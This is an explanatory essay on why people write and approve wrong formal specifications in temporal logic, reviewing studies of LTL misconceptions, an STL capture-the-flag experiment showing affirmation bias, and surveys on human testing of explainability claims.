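# Why people misspecify objectives in formal languages, even with a plain-language translation

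## Formal specifications and their plain-language translations

A formal specification states, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write specifications for computer hardware, software and, increasingly, robots. A program can then check a design against the specification or build a controller that obeys it. The program works only from the formula, so it enforces the rule as written even if the engineer has written the wrong one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people misunderstand one such language, that nothing in the process catches this mistake.

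People write formulas that do not match what they want. A plain English translation is meant to let the person who wanted the formula check it, but people still approve wrong formulas after reading the translation. Most of the research on why this happens concerns temporal logic, a family of languages for stating what must happen over time. Philosophers developed temporal logic, and the computer scientist Amir Pnueli applied it to checking programs in his 1977 paper "The Temporal Logic of Programs". His obituary in Communications of the ACM called the paper a turning point for the field.

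### Traces and operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes systems that move from one state to the next. A trace is one complete run of such a system, written as a sequence of states, each recording which basic facts are true at that moment. In the standard definition the sequence never ends, so a system that stops changing repeats its final state forever. The meaning of a formula is the set of traces that satisfy it, and all other traces violate it.

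Greenman and colleagues asked many of their survey questions about a panel of coloured lights, and the same panel is convenient for showing the four main operators. In the traces below, "dark" means no light is on, and the last state repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| always red | red is on in every state | red, red, red | red, red, dark |
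| eventually red | red is on in at least one state, now or later | dark, dark, red | dark, dark, dark |
| next red | red is on in the second state | dark, red, dark | red, dark, dark |
| red until green | green is on in some state, and red is on in every state before it | red, red, green | red, dark, green |

A trace satisfies "p until q" exactly when q holds at some position k and p holds at every position before k. A panel that shows red forever therefore violates "red until green", because it never shows green. A panel that shows green in its first state satisfies the formula, because there are no earlier positions at which it would have to show red.

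A formula with no temporal operator constrains only the first state. The formula "red", for example, is true of the trace red, dark, dark. To state a rule that applies in every state, the writer has to put "always" in front. Greenman and colleagues give the example of a lift that must eventually arrive at a floor whenever someone presses the call button there. In LTL this becomes "always (call implies eventually arrival)". Without the "always", the formula would cover only a call made in the first state.

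Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the same ideas to measured quantities such as speed or voltage, and adds time limits to the operators. Its basic facts are comparisons, such as "voltage above 80 millivolts". "Always[a,b] p" means that p holds at every moment from a to b time units from now, and "eventually[a,b] p" means that p holds at least once in that window. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) gives both definitions and includes the end points in the window. If a projector blind must stay closed for the next 300 seconds, the formula is "always[0,300] closed". Opening the blind after 200 seconds violates the formula, but opening it after 400 seconds does not.

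Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply "eventually" to a model of the human heart. The formula requires the lower chambers to activate between 180 and 240 milliseconds after each activation of the upper chambers. When the upper chambers activate at 625 milliseconds, the lower chambers must therefore respond between 805 and 865. They respond at about 835, so the trace satisfies the formula for that activation. If the only response came at 780, the trace would violate the formula, even though the response came sooner.

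Time limits can also be nested, which makes the arithmetic less obvious. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, includes a requirement that once a trigger rises, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The core of the formula is "eventually[0,600] always[0,300] (signal below 1)". If the signal drops at the last permitted moment, it has to stay low until 900 units after the trigger, but the number 900 appears in neither the English nor the formula.

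### The corridor example

Consider a robot in a building with an alarm. Its operator gives an instruction: "The robot stays out of the corridor until the alarm is off." An engineer encodes the instruction as

(not corridor) until alarm_off

Here *corridor* is true whenever the robot is in the corridor, and *alarm_off* is true whenever the alarm is silent. The formula looks like a copy of the sentence. Its exact meaning is easier to see when compared with a second formula, "always (alarm on implies not corridor)", which many people would accept as another encoding of the same instruction. Each state below lists the alarm first and the robot second, and the last state again repeats forever.

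| Trace | (not corridor) until alarm_off | always (alarm on implies not corridor) |
|---|---|---|
| on/out, on/out, off/in | satisfies | satisfies |
| on/out, on/out, on/out | violates | satisfies |
| on/out, on/in, off/in | violates | violates |
| on/out, off/out, on/in | satisfies | violates |
| off/in, on/in, on/in | satisfies | violates |

In the first trace, the robot enters in the same state that the alarm stops. The until formula allows this because it only requires the robot to stay out in earlier states.

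The until formula requires the alarm to stop eventually, so a trace in which the alarm rings forever violates it even if the robot never goes near the corridor. This is an odd requirement for a robot. No controller could guarantee the formula if the robot had no influence over the alarm. If the robot could reach the switch, a planning program might well send it to press the switch, and that plan would satisfy the formula.

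The last two traces show that the until formula stops constraining the robot once the alarm has been silent for a single state. If the alarm rings again, the robot may drive in. If the alarm is silent at the start, the formula never constrains the robot at all. Logicians also have a "weak" until, which doesn't require the second condition ever to come true. Using it here would fix the problem with the endless alarm, but the robot could still drive in when the alarm rings a second time.

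Papers on STL also define until slightly differently. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) require the first condition to hold up to and including the switching moment, so under their definition the robot could not enter as the alarm falls silent. Roop and colleagues exclude that moment, as LTL does. Maler and Ničković exclude the starting moment as well, and because their recordings are finite, they count the formula as violated if the alarm is still ringing when the recording ends. The verdicts in the table follow the LTL definition.

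### Intent, sentence and formula

The corridor instruction involves three separate things: what the operator wants, the sentence the operator said, and the formula the engineer wrote. Ye and Yin draw the same distinction and define a correct formula as one whose behaviours match the intent. Under this definition, a formula can match the sentence and still be incorrect. Resemblance to a reference formula does not determine correctness either, because formulas that look different can mean the same thing, as "not eventually not red" and "always red" do.

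A mismatch can arise between any two of the intent, the plain-language sentence and the formula. The first can occur when a person puts the intent into words. Ye and Yin observe that people who write requirements routinely leave out thresholds, triggering conditions and the period a rule should cover, and would correct the omission at once if they saw the consequences. The heart model of Roop and colleagues seems to contain a subtler case. One of its rules is meant to prevent premature beats. The sentence requires the voltage in the lower chambers to be below a threshold at some point between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after each beat, and the formula expresses this accurately with an "eventually" over that window. But a heart racing at one short beat every 300 milliseconds also dips below the threshold at some point in the window, so it satisfies both the sentence and the formula, and the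 rule fails to serve its stated purpose.

Encoding the sentence in a formal language is a separate step with its own errors. If an operator means "never in the corridor while the alarm rings" but writes a sentence containing "until", and an engineer uses the formal connective *until* because of that word, the formula won't match what the operator meant, though neither person was necessarily careless.

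Someone who later reads the formula, or a translation of it, may take it to mean something else, for instance that the alarm is allowed to ring forever. Greenman and colleagues tested encoding and reading separately by asking people to translate English into LTL and LTL into English. They also showed people a formula and one trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. This tests people's grasp of the operators without relying on their English.

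A reader who understands every operator correctly must still judge whether all the behaviours the formula allows are acceptable, including those nobody has pointed out. The second ringing of the alarm is easy to assess when it is listed in a table, but a reader who has only the formula must first think of it.

Engineers call this last task validation, which means checking that the specification matches the intent. Verification checks that the system meets the specification, and computers do much of it. A controller that keeps the robot out of the corridor during the first alarm and sends it in during the second would pass verification against the until formula, with a mathematical proof. Running the checker does not reliably expose the mistake because, as Greenman and colleagues note, the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way, so the tool finds no counterexample.

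### Ways to translate a formula

How much a plain-language translation helps with validation depends on how it was made. The most literal method replaces each symbol with a word. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) prepared such a version for an experiment in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, replacing the STL symbols with English words, putting each proposition on its own line and indenting the nested blocks. This keeps the whole structure of the formula, including which conditions belong together, and a reader can trace every phrase back to a symbol. However, the exact meaning of each logical operator now depends on an everyday word. The corridor formula becomes roughly "not in the corridor, until the alarm is off", which repeats the human operator's own sentence. Greenman and colleagues met the same difficulty when marking their surveys, because a participant who translates "Red until Green" as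 "Red is on until Green is on" reveals little about what they understand.

A translator can explain each operator more fully, but these explanations vary too. Greenman and colleagues explain "x until y" as "y eventually holds and x holds until that point". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) explains it as x being true at least until y becomes true, but leaves out that y must ever become true.

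Structured templates are fixed sentence frames that a designer words carefully once and then reuses. A frame for "until" might yield "At some moment the alarm is off, and the robot is outside the corridor at every moment before the first such moment." This sentence is stiff but matches the formula exactly. *Formal Specifications from Natural Language* (2022) describes a grammar for English sentences with the same structure as the grammar of LTL. The grammar allows "not" only directly before a basic fact, because English verbs change form when negated, so "not eventually corridor" would first have to become "always not corridor". *Formal Consistency Checking over Specifications in Natural Languages* (2014) goes in the other direction, using a program to derive LTL from a restricted form of English. Dwyer and colleagues collected common patterns from industrial and academic examples, and Menghi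 and colleagues collected patterns for robot missions. Templates keep the meaning fixed, but deeply nested formulas produce sentences few people would want to read, and a catalogue of patterns has no entry for an unusual rule.

Free paraphrase gives the most readable English. A person may translate "not eventually not red" as "red is always on", which drops the formula's structure but keeps its meaning and is much easier to understand. Free paraphrase can also change the meaning. "Keep the robot out of the corridor while the alarm is ringing" is a natural paraphrase of the corridor formula, but it is wrong because it expresses the standing rule.

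Language models now write many of these paraphrases. A back-translation restates a machine-written formula in plain language so that the person who made the request can check it. In one session that Ye and Yin report, a user asked for a projector blind to remain closed for the next 5 minutes, and the model produced a formula with "eventually" where it needed "always". The back-translation read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", and the user noticed and corrected the error. *nl2spec* (2023) pairs each phrase of a sentence with a fragment of the formula. One of its examples pairs "Between 2s and 6s" with an "always" over that window, although in other sentences the same phrase could just as well introduce an "eventually".

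Developers try to limit the model's freedom through its instructions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) instructs the model to keep every symbol for a basic fact, give the exact numbers for every time limit, and avoid adding or dropping conditions. It also requires a single English sentence without brackets, which loses the indentation that shows how the parts of a long formula group together. With a second prompt, a model scores the paraphrase against the original instruction on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The scoring model sees only those two sentences, so anything the author meant but didn't write cannot affect the score.

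### Why people expect translations to work

Many researchers treat temporal logic as readable almost by definition. Its symbols and numbers have fixed meanings, its formulas are often short, and each formula can be translated directly into English. None of this is true of the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of readability and found 25. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

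Ye and Yin argue that turning a request into a formula is hard because the request may be ambiguous or incomplete. Translating a formula into English is easier because the formula has one exact meaning, and a translator can read the thresholds, time limits and logical connections straight off it. A reliable translation back into English could then make up for an unreliable translation into logic, because the user would notice the errors and ask for changes. Ye and Yin seem largely right that translating into English is easier, at least for short formulas. But their remedy depends on users judging an accurate translation correctly, and the people Siu and colleagues tested often judged translated specifications wrongly.

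## An experiment on judging specifications from formulas, English and decision trees

Siu and colleagues gave 62 people short STL specifications and asked whether a team of robots obeying each one was guaranteed to win a game. They showed some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants answered 45% correctly on average, and the researchers detected no benefit from the English.

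### The task

The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it back to their home region without running into red robots, which appeared only in some cases and never moved. Each case consisted of a starting map and a specification that limited the plans the blue team could follow. Participants could answer that the specification was valid (every permitted plan wins), invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or invalid because it permits a plan that loses. The "no plan" answer was separate because a specification that permits no plans also permits no losing plans, so it would otherwise count as valid.

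Three invented cases, simpler than those in the experiment, show the difference. A single blue robot starts at home and moves one square per step. The flag is six squares away, and there is a clear route past the one red robot.

| Specification | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| eventually[0,20] (at flag and eventually[0,20] at home), and always[0,40] clear of red | Valid | Every permitted plan takes the robot to the flag and then home, clear of red throughout |
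| eventually[0,4] at flag, and always[0,40] clear of red | No plan possible | The robot needs six steps to reach the flag |
| eventually[0,20] at flag, and eventually[0,20] at home, and always[0,40] clear of red | Allows a loss | The robot may go to the flag and stay there |

In English, the middle condition of the last specification becomes roughly "at some time between step 0 and step 20, the robot is at home". Most readers would understand that easily, but the robot is already at home at step 0, so it meets the condition before it moves, and nothing requires it to return. Someone can understand every line and still approve the specification, unless they happen to think of a robot that stops at the flag.

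The decision trees put each basic condition at a branching point, and the reader followed the branches to see whether the specification permitted a plan. Siu and colleagues included trees because some programs that learn STL from data output them, and because machine-learning researchers often describe trees as inherently readable.

### Participants and procedure

Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public. Siu and colleagues also wrote to research groups in formal methods, the field that develops and uses formal specifications, but excluded groups they had ties to. Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5 and could explain the rating. Some mistook everyday arithmetic for formal logic, so the researchers lowered ratings that the explanations did not support. They did not raise any. This left 13 people with a rating of 4 or 5, whom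 the researchers treated as the "familiar" group, and 49 others.

Participants first learned the rules of the game, the STL notation and how to read the trees. They then answered practice questions in all three formats and got feedback on each answer. In the main experiment, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer earned another $25.

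The specifications were short by engineering standards, with 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets amounted to a paragraph of text at most, far less than a real system would need.

The researchers expected four things to improve accuracy and confidence: more familiarity with formal methods, more education, simpler specifications, and a format other than the raw formula.

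### Results

Scores varied widely, with a mean of 13.6 out of 30 (45%) and a standard deviation of 6.1 (20 percentage points). Siu and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each factor related to the chance of a correct answer when the others were held fixed, then ran separate tests on the factors that mattered.

| Factor | Result in the regression | Further result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the specification really was valid | Significant (p < 0.001) | More right than wrong answers on valid cases (d = 0.82); more wrong than right on cases that allowed a loss (d = −1.12) |
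| Familiarity with formal methods | Significant (p < 0.001) | Weak correlation with score (0.279, p = 0.019) |
| Education | Significant (p = 0.014) | Correlation with score not significant (p = 0.079) |
| Format: formula, English or tree | Not significant | |
| Complexity: nesting and number of symbols | Not significant | Slight trend towards more errors on complex cases |
| Age | Not significant | |

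The statistic d measures a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. A positive value here means participants gave more right answers than wrong ones. They did well on valid specifications and badly on specifications that would have let the blue team lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

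The paper's account of these tests doesn't give separate accuracy percentages for valid and invalid cases. However, half the cases were valid and overall accuracy was about 45%. Participants got more than half of the valid cases right, so they must have got fewer than about 40% of the invalid cases right.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. Its rank correlation with score was 0.279, so it accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in participants' score ranks. The familiar group also gave the three possible answers in about the same proportions as everyone else. The largest difference was in how often they answered "no plan", and it didn't meet the stricter threshold the researchers set for multiple comparisons. So there's no sign that people who knew formal methods were noticeably more suspicious of the specifications, although a group of 13 is too small to rule it out.

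The regression results for familiarity and education probably look more certain than they are. Each participant gave 30 answers, and none of the listed predictors identifies which answers came from the same person. If the regression treated all 1,860 answers as independent, it overstated how much evidence 62 people provide about the effect of education. The correlations avoid this problem by using one score per person, and they are weaker for both factors.

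### Comparison with guessing

The average score of 45%, or 13.6 out of 30, falls between two scores a person could get without reading the specifications. Someone choosing among the three answers at random would get a third of the cases right, or 10. Someone who answered "valid" every time would get about 15 right, because half of the cases were valid. These baselines are calculated from the study's design and are not among its published results.

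Participants scored an average of 1.4 cases lower than someone who approves everything would, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. With 62 people and this much variation, the standard error of the mean is about 0.8 of a case, so the gap is a little under two standard errors. Their mean of 13.6 is more than four standard errors above random guessing, so they did get something from the specifications, or at least from noticing that "valid" was the safest answer.

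The scoring also gave no credit to participants who rejected a specification that allowed a loss but did so in the mistaken belief that no plan could satisfy it. If they had only had to accept or reject each specification, their score would therefore have been at least 45%, while approving everything would still have scored 50%. The scoring also makes the affirmation bias a little harder to establish, because a wrong answer on a specification that allowed a loss could be "no plan" as well as "valid". But MIT News reported that people trusted the specifications too readily and ignored rule sets that allowed losses, which suggests that many of the errors were approvals.

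Even with these allowances, the result is poor for anyone who wants to use human review as a safeguard. The purpose of review is to find wrong specifications, so a reviewer who approves everything is useless, no matter how many of the specifications are right. Participants did worst at finding the wrong ones.

### Evidence for the bias in other data

To see whether the affirmation bias appeared elsewhere, Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked people whether a single trace satisfied an LTL formula. The respondents were two groups of students from an applied logic course and one group of researchers who already knew LTL. They did better than the capture-the-flag participants. All three groups gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones when the trace satisfied the formula. When it did not, the difference was not significant in one group, and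 in another the ranges of right and wrong scores overlapped.

The pattern runs in the same direction as the bias in the game, but it is weak evidence. A difference that is significant for matches but not for mismatches does not establish that its size differs between the two. The affirmation bias also did not reappear in a follow-up by a different team that included Siu. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) offered only two possible answers and no English version. Accuracy was 65%, and neither true validity nor familiarity nor education had a significant effect. The bias in the 2023 data is large, and there are psychological reasons to expect something like it, but its size seems to depend on the task.

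### Confidence and preference

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but Siu and colleagues describe it as negligible in practice (d = 0.09). It was about the same size among the 49 less familiar participants (d = 0.123). The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

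If a team let reviewers approve the specifications they felt sure about and sent the doubtful ones for more checking, these figures suggest that the doubtful group would contain only slightly more of the errors than the approved group. Reviewers trained in formal methods would be somewhat more accurate, but their confidence would be an even poorer guide to which approvals to trust. The study included only 13 such people, so the claim about them is less certain than the claim about reviewers in general.

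After the experiment, participants rated the three formats and tended to prefer the English text, though the differences in rating were small. Several wrote that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out, or that the text was closer to natural language. Some found the decision trees the hardest format, while others found them the easiest. The preference for English did not correspond to better scores, so asking people which format they find clearest is not a good substitute for measuring what they can do with it.

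### Reading a specification and judging every plan

Participants may have scored low because they misread the specifications, or because they read them correctly but failed to work out everything the rules allowed. The task required both accurate reading and this further reasoning. To approve a specification correctly, a participant had to be satisfied that no permitted plan loses, and even a small grid allows a very large number of plans. A single losing plan was enough to reject a specification, but the participant had to think of it.

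The experiment can't separate these sources, but the comparison with the trace questions hints that searching through possible plans adds difficulty. People did better at judging a single trace, which requires knowledge of the operators but no such search. However, the people who answered the trace questions had all studied or used LTL, and they chose between two answers while the capture-the-flag participants chose among three, so the gap doesn't measure the difficulty of the search alone.

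A study of people with no background in logic supports the same conclusion. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system for finding video clips of a car driven by an AI program on a simulated motorway. Users choose from drop-down menus how the clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the software converts their choices into a restricted form of LTL for finite traces. Forty members of the public took about ten minutes of training, passed short quizzes and tried out the system. They then answered six multiple-choice questions that asked them to match a query to a clip, a description to a query, or a query to a description. On four of the questions, about 90% answered correctly, and on all six they did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

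Matching a query to an English description is close to what someone does when reading a translation, and these laypeople mostly did it well. This suggests that people without training can connect a temporal rule with an account of what it means. But their task was easier than reading a translation of a formula. They never saw a formula, the menus ruled out nested operators, and they had to pick the best of four options without deciding whether any was good enough. They also never had to consider every clip that a query would allow.

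Amitai and colleagues trace about 90% of the wrong answers to two causes. Some participants mixed up "behind" and "in front of", an ordinary confusion about which car the word refers to. Others did not understand the condition on the middle of the clip, and most often ignored it. In one question, all four options fitted the start and end of the clip, so only that condition could determine the answer. Similar neglect would be harmful in capture the flag, where a specification can describe the right destination but leave out what has to happen on the way.

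Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, which would bring the reviewing task closer to this design. Reviewers could then no longer simply agree with what is on the screen. Siu and colleagues did not test the idea, and it would work only if someone could supply suitable alternatives, at least one of them correct.

### How much the result says about English translations

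Siu and colleagues tested only a literal translation, which replaces each symbol with a word. Readers of this translation don't need to remember what the symbols mean, so the researchers reasonably conclude that forgotten or unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the poor scores. But the translation keeps every nested condition of the original and does not state its consequences. The experiment provides no evidence about sentence frames that do state them, such as "the robot need not return home after reaching the flag."

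The English version may have had a small effect even though the study found no significant difference between formats. If the three formats appeared equally often, each received about 620 answers. By a rough calculation, two formats would then have to differ by five or six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. This also assumes that the cases were about equally hard in each format. On these assumptions, the study is fair evidence that this English version did not produce a large improvement, say from 45% to 60%, but a gain of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

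The finding is also limited to people with some training, because all the participants had learned the STL notation and practised with it before the main questions. A customer or a safety officer who has never learned the notation may well need an English version to read a specification at all, but the experiment didn't compare formats for such people.

Some features of the study probably made the task harder than a real review. The participants were new to the game, while an engineer usually knows the system. Siu and colleagues note that even specialists in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand in this way, and suggest that experience in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful. The participants also did not know how often the specifications were wrong, whereas real reviewers usually have some expectation, right or not. A participant who approved a bad rule lost 67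 cents, while a real reviewer may face serious consequences.

Other features made the task easier. The specifications were short and the red robots stood still. Most importantly, the participants knew exactly what counted as success, because the rules of the game defined it. Someone who commissions a real robot often has to work out what they want while reading the specification, and may not have decided what should happen in unusual situations. The researchers do not claim that their 45% predicts performance in real projects. Since some differences made the task harder and others made it easier, it would be difficult to say whether the true figure is higher or lower.

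### How often researchers test such claims

Hardly anyone else seems to have measured the same thing, which gives this experiment more weight despite its limits. Siu and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed readability, but none of those had tested it on outsiders. Three of the 25 cited supporting research from the social sciences but did not use it in designing their methods.

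The scoring method came from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), which applied it to a reading list for a workshop on explaining the decisions of AI systems. Of the 17 articles on the list that were about explanation, four evaluated their methods with data on human behaviour. Miller and colleagues call their survey illustrative. The temporal-logic survey is also small, with 25 papers, and its search terms could miss relevant studies. It counts papers that call specifications readable, so it could leave out a study that tested how people misread them, like that of Greenman and colleagues. The survey therefore shows that researchers who called specifications readable had not tested that claim, but not that nobody had studied readers.

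Siu later took part in a much larger survey of explainable AI in general. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview" or "human experiment" and read the 253 papers that matched. In 128 of these, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, the researchers had tested their method on people.

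The true share is very likely higher. Suh and colleagues counted the roughly 18,000 remaining papers as having no human test, but a paper could easily describe one in other words or mention it only in the main text. They acknowledge this difficulty and point out that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated their methods with users. The search method is probably a large part of why the figure is as low as 0.7%, though both surveys found no such test in most papers.

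Of the 128 papers that did involve people, 13 did not report how many took part, and some tested only two or three specialists. Suh and colleagues also found that many evaluations only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was plainly worse. The capture-the-flag experiment illustrates the problem with relying on such questions, because its participants would have called the English text the clearest of the three formats but were no more accurate when they used it.

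## The view that people misunderstand the operators

The participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did no better with English words than with symbols, perhaps because they misunderstood what the operators mean. Someone who thinks that "red until blue" lets blue stay off forever will probably read an English sentence containing "until" the same way, so replacing the symbol with the word doesn't correct the error. On this view, people write and approve wrong formulas because the logic they have in mind differs slightly from the logic their software uses.

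Greenman and colleagues looked for such beliefs after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it. The researchers distinguish a misconception, which is a wrong idea, from a mistake, which may also come from tiredness, a slip of the hand or a misread question. They give the example of children who think × means addition and so answer 7 to 4 × 3, whereas a careless child might give any answer. To show that people hold a misconception, researchers need the specific wrong answers it would produce, preferably from many people and on more than one question.

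### Four rounds of questions

| Round | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, spring 2020 | 90 students | Translate between LTL and English, and write new questions |
| 2, spring 2021 | 57 students | 19 questions about a panel of coloured lights |
| 3, summer 2021 | 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 9 questions each, a random selection from round 2 |
| 4, spring 2022 | 11 students | 19 questions about a locomotive, with the students thinking aloud |

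The students came from successive years of one applied logic course at a private American university. Of the 29 researchers, 22 worked at least partly on formal methods.

Experts easily overlook what beginners find hard, so in round 1 the instructor wrote only eight questions in each direction and the students wrote the rest. A program called Quizius chose which questions to show next, balancing new ones against those that had already produced disagreement. The researchers identified 15 suspected misconceptions from the students' 177 questions and almost 1,800 answers. Some of these did not last. For example, several students in round 1 thought that "next red" means red is off now, but nobody made that error in the later rounds.

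From round 2 onwards, participants also judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. The researchers added this task because round 1 had not directly tested understanding of the operators' basic meaning. In round 4, a researcher listened over a video call while each student explained their reasoning.

Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers using a code book, a list of error types with rules for recognising each one. Eight of its eleven labels describe errors of meaning. The others cover missing brackets, formulas that fit another reasonable reading of the question, and answers too muddled to classify. After 18 revisions of the code book, they independently labelled 28 formulas. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

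### Error rates for reading and writing

| Task | Students, round 2 | Researchers, round 3 | Students, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a trace | about 12% | about 3% | about 14% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Greenman and colleagues give the percentages for the two translation tasks. The figures for traces are their counts of coded errors divided by the number of answers, and may be slightly too low because some wrong answers may have no code. The researchers who took part did better than the students on every task, but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong.

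Writing a formula is harder than reading one partly because the writer has to work out the structure, which the reader is given. In one question, people had to write a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. That sentence is short, but it requires red to be on in some state, off in every earlier state, and off in every later state. A correct formula is "(not red) until (red and next always not red)". Several people wrote "eventually (red and next always not red)", which doesn't require red to be off in the earlier states. The trace red, dark, red, dark satisfies it, even though red comes on twice.

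The people who wrote this formula seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first state in which red is on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in four of the researchers' answers, in the answers of twelve students in round 2 and three in round 4, and in a published robotics paper. But someone who understands "eventually" could write the same formula by forgetting to rule out earlier flashes. The formula alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

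The marking was also stricter for writing, because a formula had to have the right meaning, while an English translation could pass by repeating the word "until". The difference in error rates may also partly reflect the choice of questions, since only one of the five sentences for translation into LTL matched one of the five formulas for translation into English. Writing was harder than reading for these questions in all three groups, but Greenman and colleagues leave open whether it is harder in general.

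### Four misconceptions

On each trace below, the true meaning of a formula and a common misunderstanding of it give different results. "Dark" again means that no light is on. The last state of each trace repeats forever.

| Formula | Wrong belief | Trace | True verdict | Verdict under the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red until blue | Blue need never come on | red, red, red | violates | satisfies |
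| red until blue | Red must go off when blue comes on | red, red and blue, red and blue | satisfies | violates |
| red implies next next next red | The rule applies in every state | dark, red, dark, dark, dark | satisfies | violates |
| eventually red, and always (red implies always not red) | The part after "implies" starts in the next state | dark, red, dark | violates | satisfies |

Some people treat *until* as the weak until, which doesn't require the end condition ever to occur. This misconception accounts for 29 of the 64 coded trace errors in round 2 and nine of the 14 in round 4. Two of the researchers' trace answers also show it.

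Some people read "until" as **mutually exclusive**, so they expect the first condition to stop when the second begins. The formula "(red until blue) and always red" is a good test for both misconceptions about until. It means that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. Someone who has the weak until in mind would reduce it to "red is always on", because the first half would then add nothing. Someone who expects red to go off would conclude that no trace can satisfy the formula, a wrong answer that Greenman and colleagues use as an example in their slides.

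*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the word "until" can suggest either that the first condition must stop or that it may continue. If a robot's motor is always on until the robot reaches its destination, most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival. If a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it could reasonably stay a little longer. The formal operator has the same meaning in both cases and never requires the first condition to stop.

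**The missing "always".** Without "always" in front, "red implies next next next red" applies only if red is on in the first state, so it doesn't constrain a red light that first comes on in the second. People still read it as a rule about every time red is on. When writing formulas, they often left out an "always" that they needed. This was the most common writing error, with 47 cases in round 2, seven in round 3 and ten in round 4, and it occurred at least once on every writing question in every round. The missing "always" can also belong inside a formula. An author who needs "always (x implies always y)" may write "always (x implies y)", which lets y stop as soon as x does.

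Some errors place a term at the wrong moment. The last formula in the table is an attempt at "red is on in exactly one state". Its author expected "always not red" to begin after the red state, but both sides of an implication apply to the same state. The formula therefore requires red to be off in a state where it is on, so no trace can satisfy it. The author needed a "next" before the second "always". Some participants similarly wrote "x and y" when they meant "x and then y". PSL, a specification language for hardware, has an implication whose right side starts one state later, and Greenman and colleagues take these errors as support for including such an operator.

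These errors have different consequences. A program that tries to build a controller for an impossible formula will fail, which gives the author a reason to recheck the formula. A formula that lacks an "always" is usually too permissive, so the program can produce a controller that obeys the rule only at the start.

Even researchers who study these errors can misread a formula. Greenman and colleagues describe a formula that students wrote, "(always red) until (not red)", as impossible to satisfy. But a trace in which red is off in the first state satisfies it under the definition in their own appendix, because the left side has no earlier states to constrain.

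### The corridor formula under each belief about until

The two misconceptions about "until" lead to different mistakes with "(not corridor) until alarm_off". Each state lists the alarm first and the robot second.

| Trace | True verdict | If the alarm may ring forever | If until is exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| on/out, on/out, off/in | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| on/out, on/out, on/out | violates | satisfies | violates |
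| on/out, on/out, off/out | satisfies | satisfies | violates |

An operator who assumes the weak until thinks the formula is satisfied if the alarm rings forever and the robot waits outside. That is probably what the operator wants, so the formula looks right. Because of this misreading, the operator doesn't notice that the formula also requires the alarm to stop, and has no reason to expect a planning program to send the robot to the switch.

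The exclusive reading concerns what happens after the alarm. The first condition is that the robot is not in the corridor, so someone who expects that condition to end will think the formula makes the robot enter the corridor. A robot operator who wants interrupted deliveries to resume might approve the formula for that reason, but the robot could stay outside forever without violating it. A robot operator who does not want the robot to enter might reject the formula because of the same misreading.

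An English translation that keeps the word "until" does not correct either belief. The structured sentence given earlier, which states that at some moment the alarm is off, would contradict the first belief. It would contradict the second only if it also stated that the robot may remain outside.

### The count for round 4

The published figures for the weak until misconception in round 4 do not quite agree. In discussing the translations from LTL to English, *Little Tricky Logic* attributes this misconception to 9 of the 11 students, but the table for that task contains only six such answers, while the table for the trace task contains nine. The same passage attributes the misconception to half of the round 2 students, which also fits the trace task (29 answers from 57 students) slightly better than the translation task (26 answers).

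The researchers most likely took the figure from the trace task or counted people across tasks. The *Accepted Artifact for Little Tricky Logic* (2022) makes the labelled answers public, so it should be possible to settle this. Until then, the safest figures are nine errors in judging traces and six in translating formulas.

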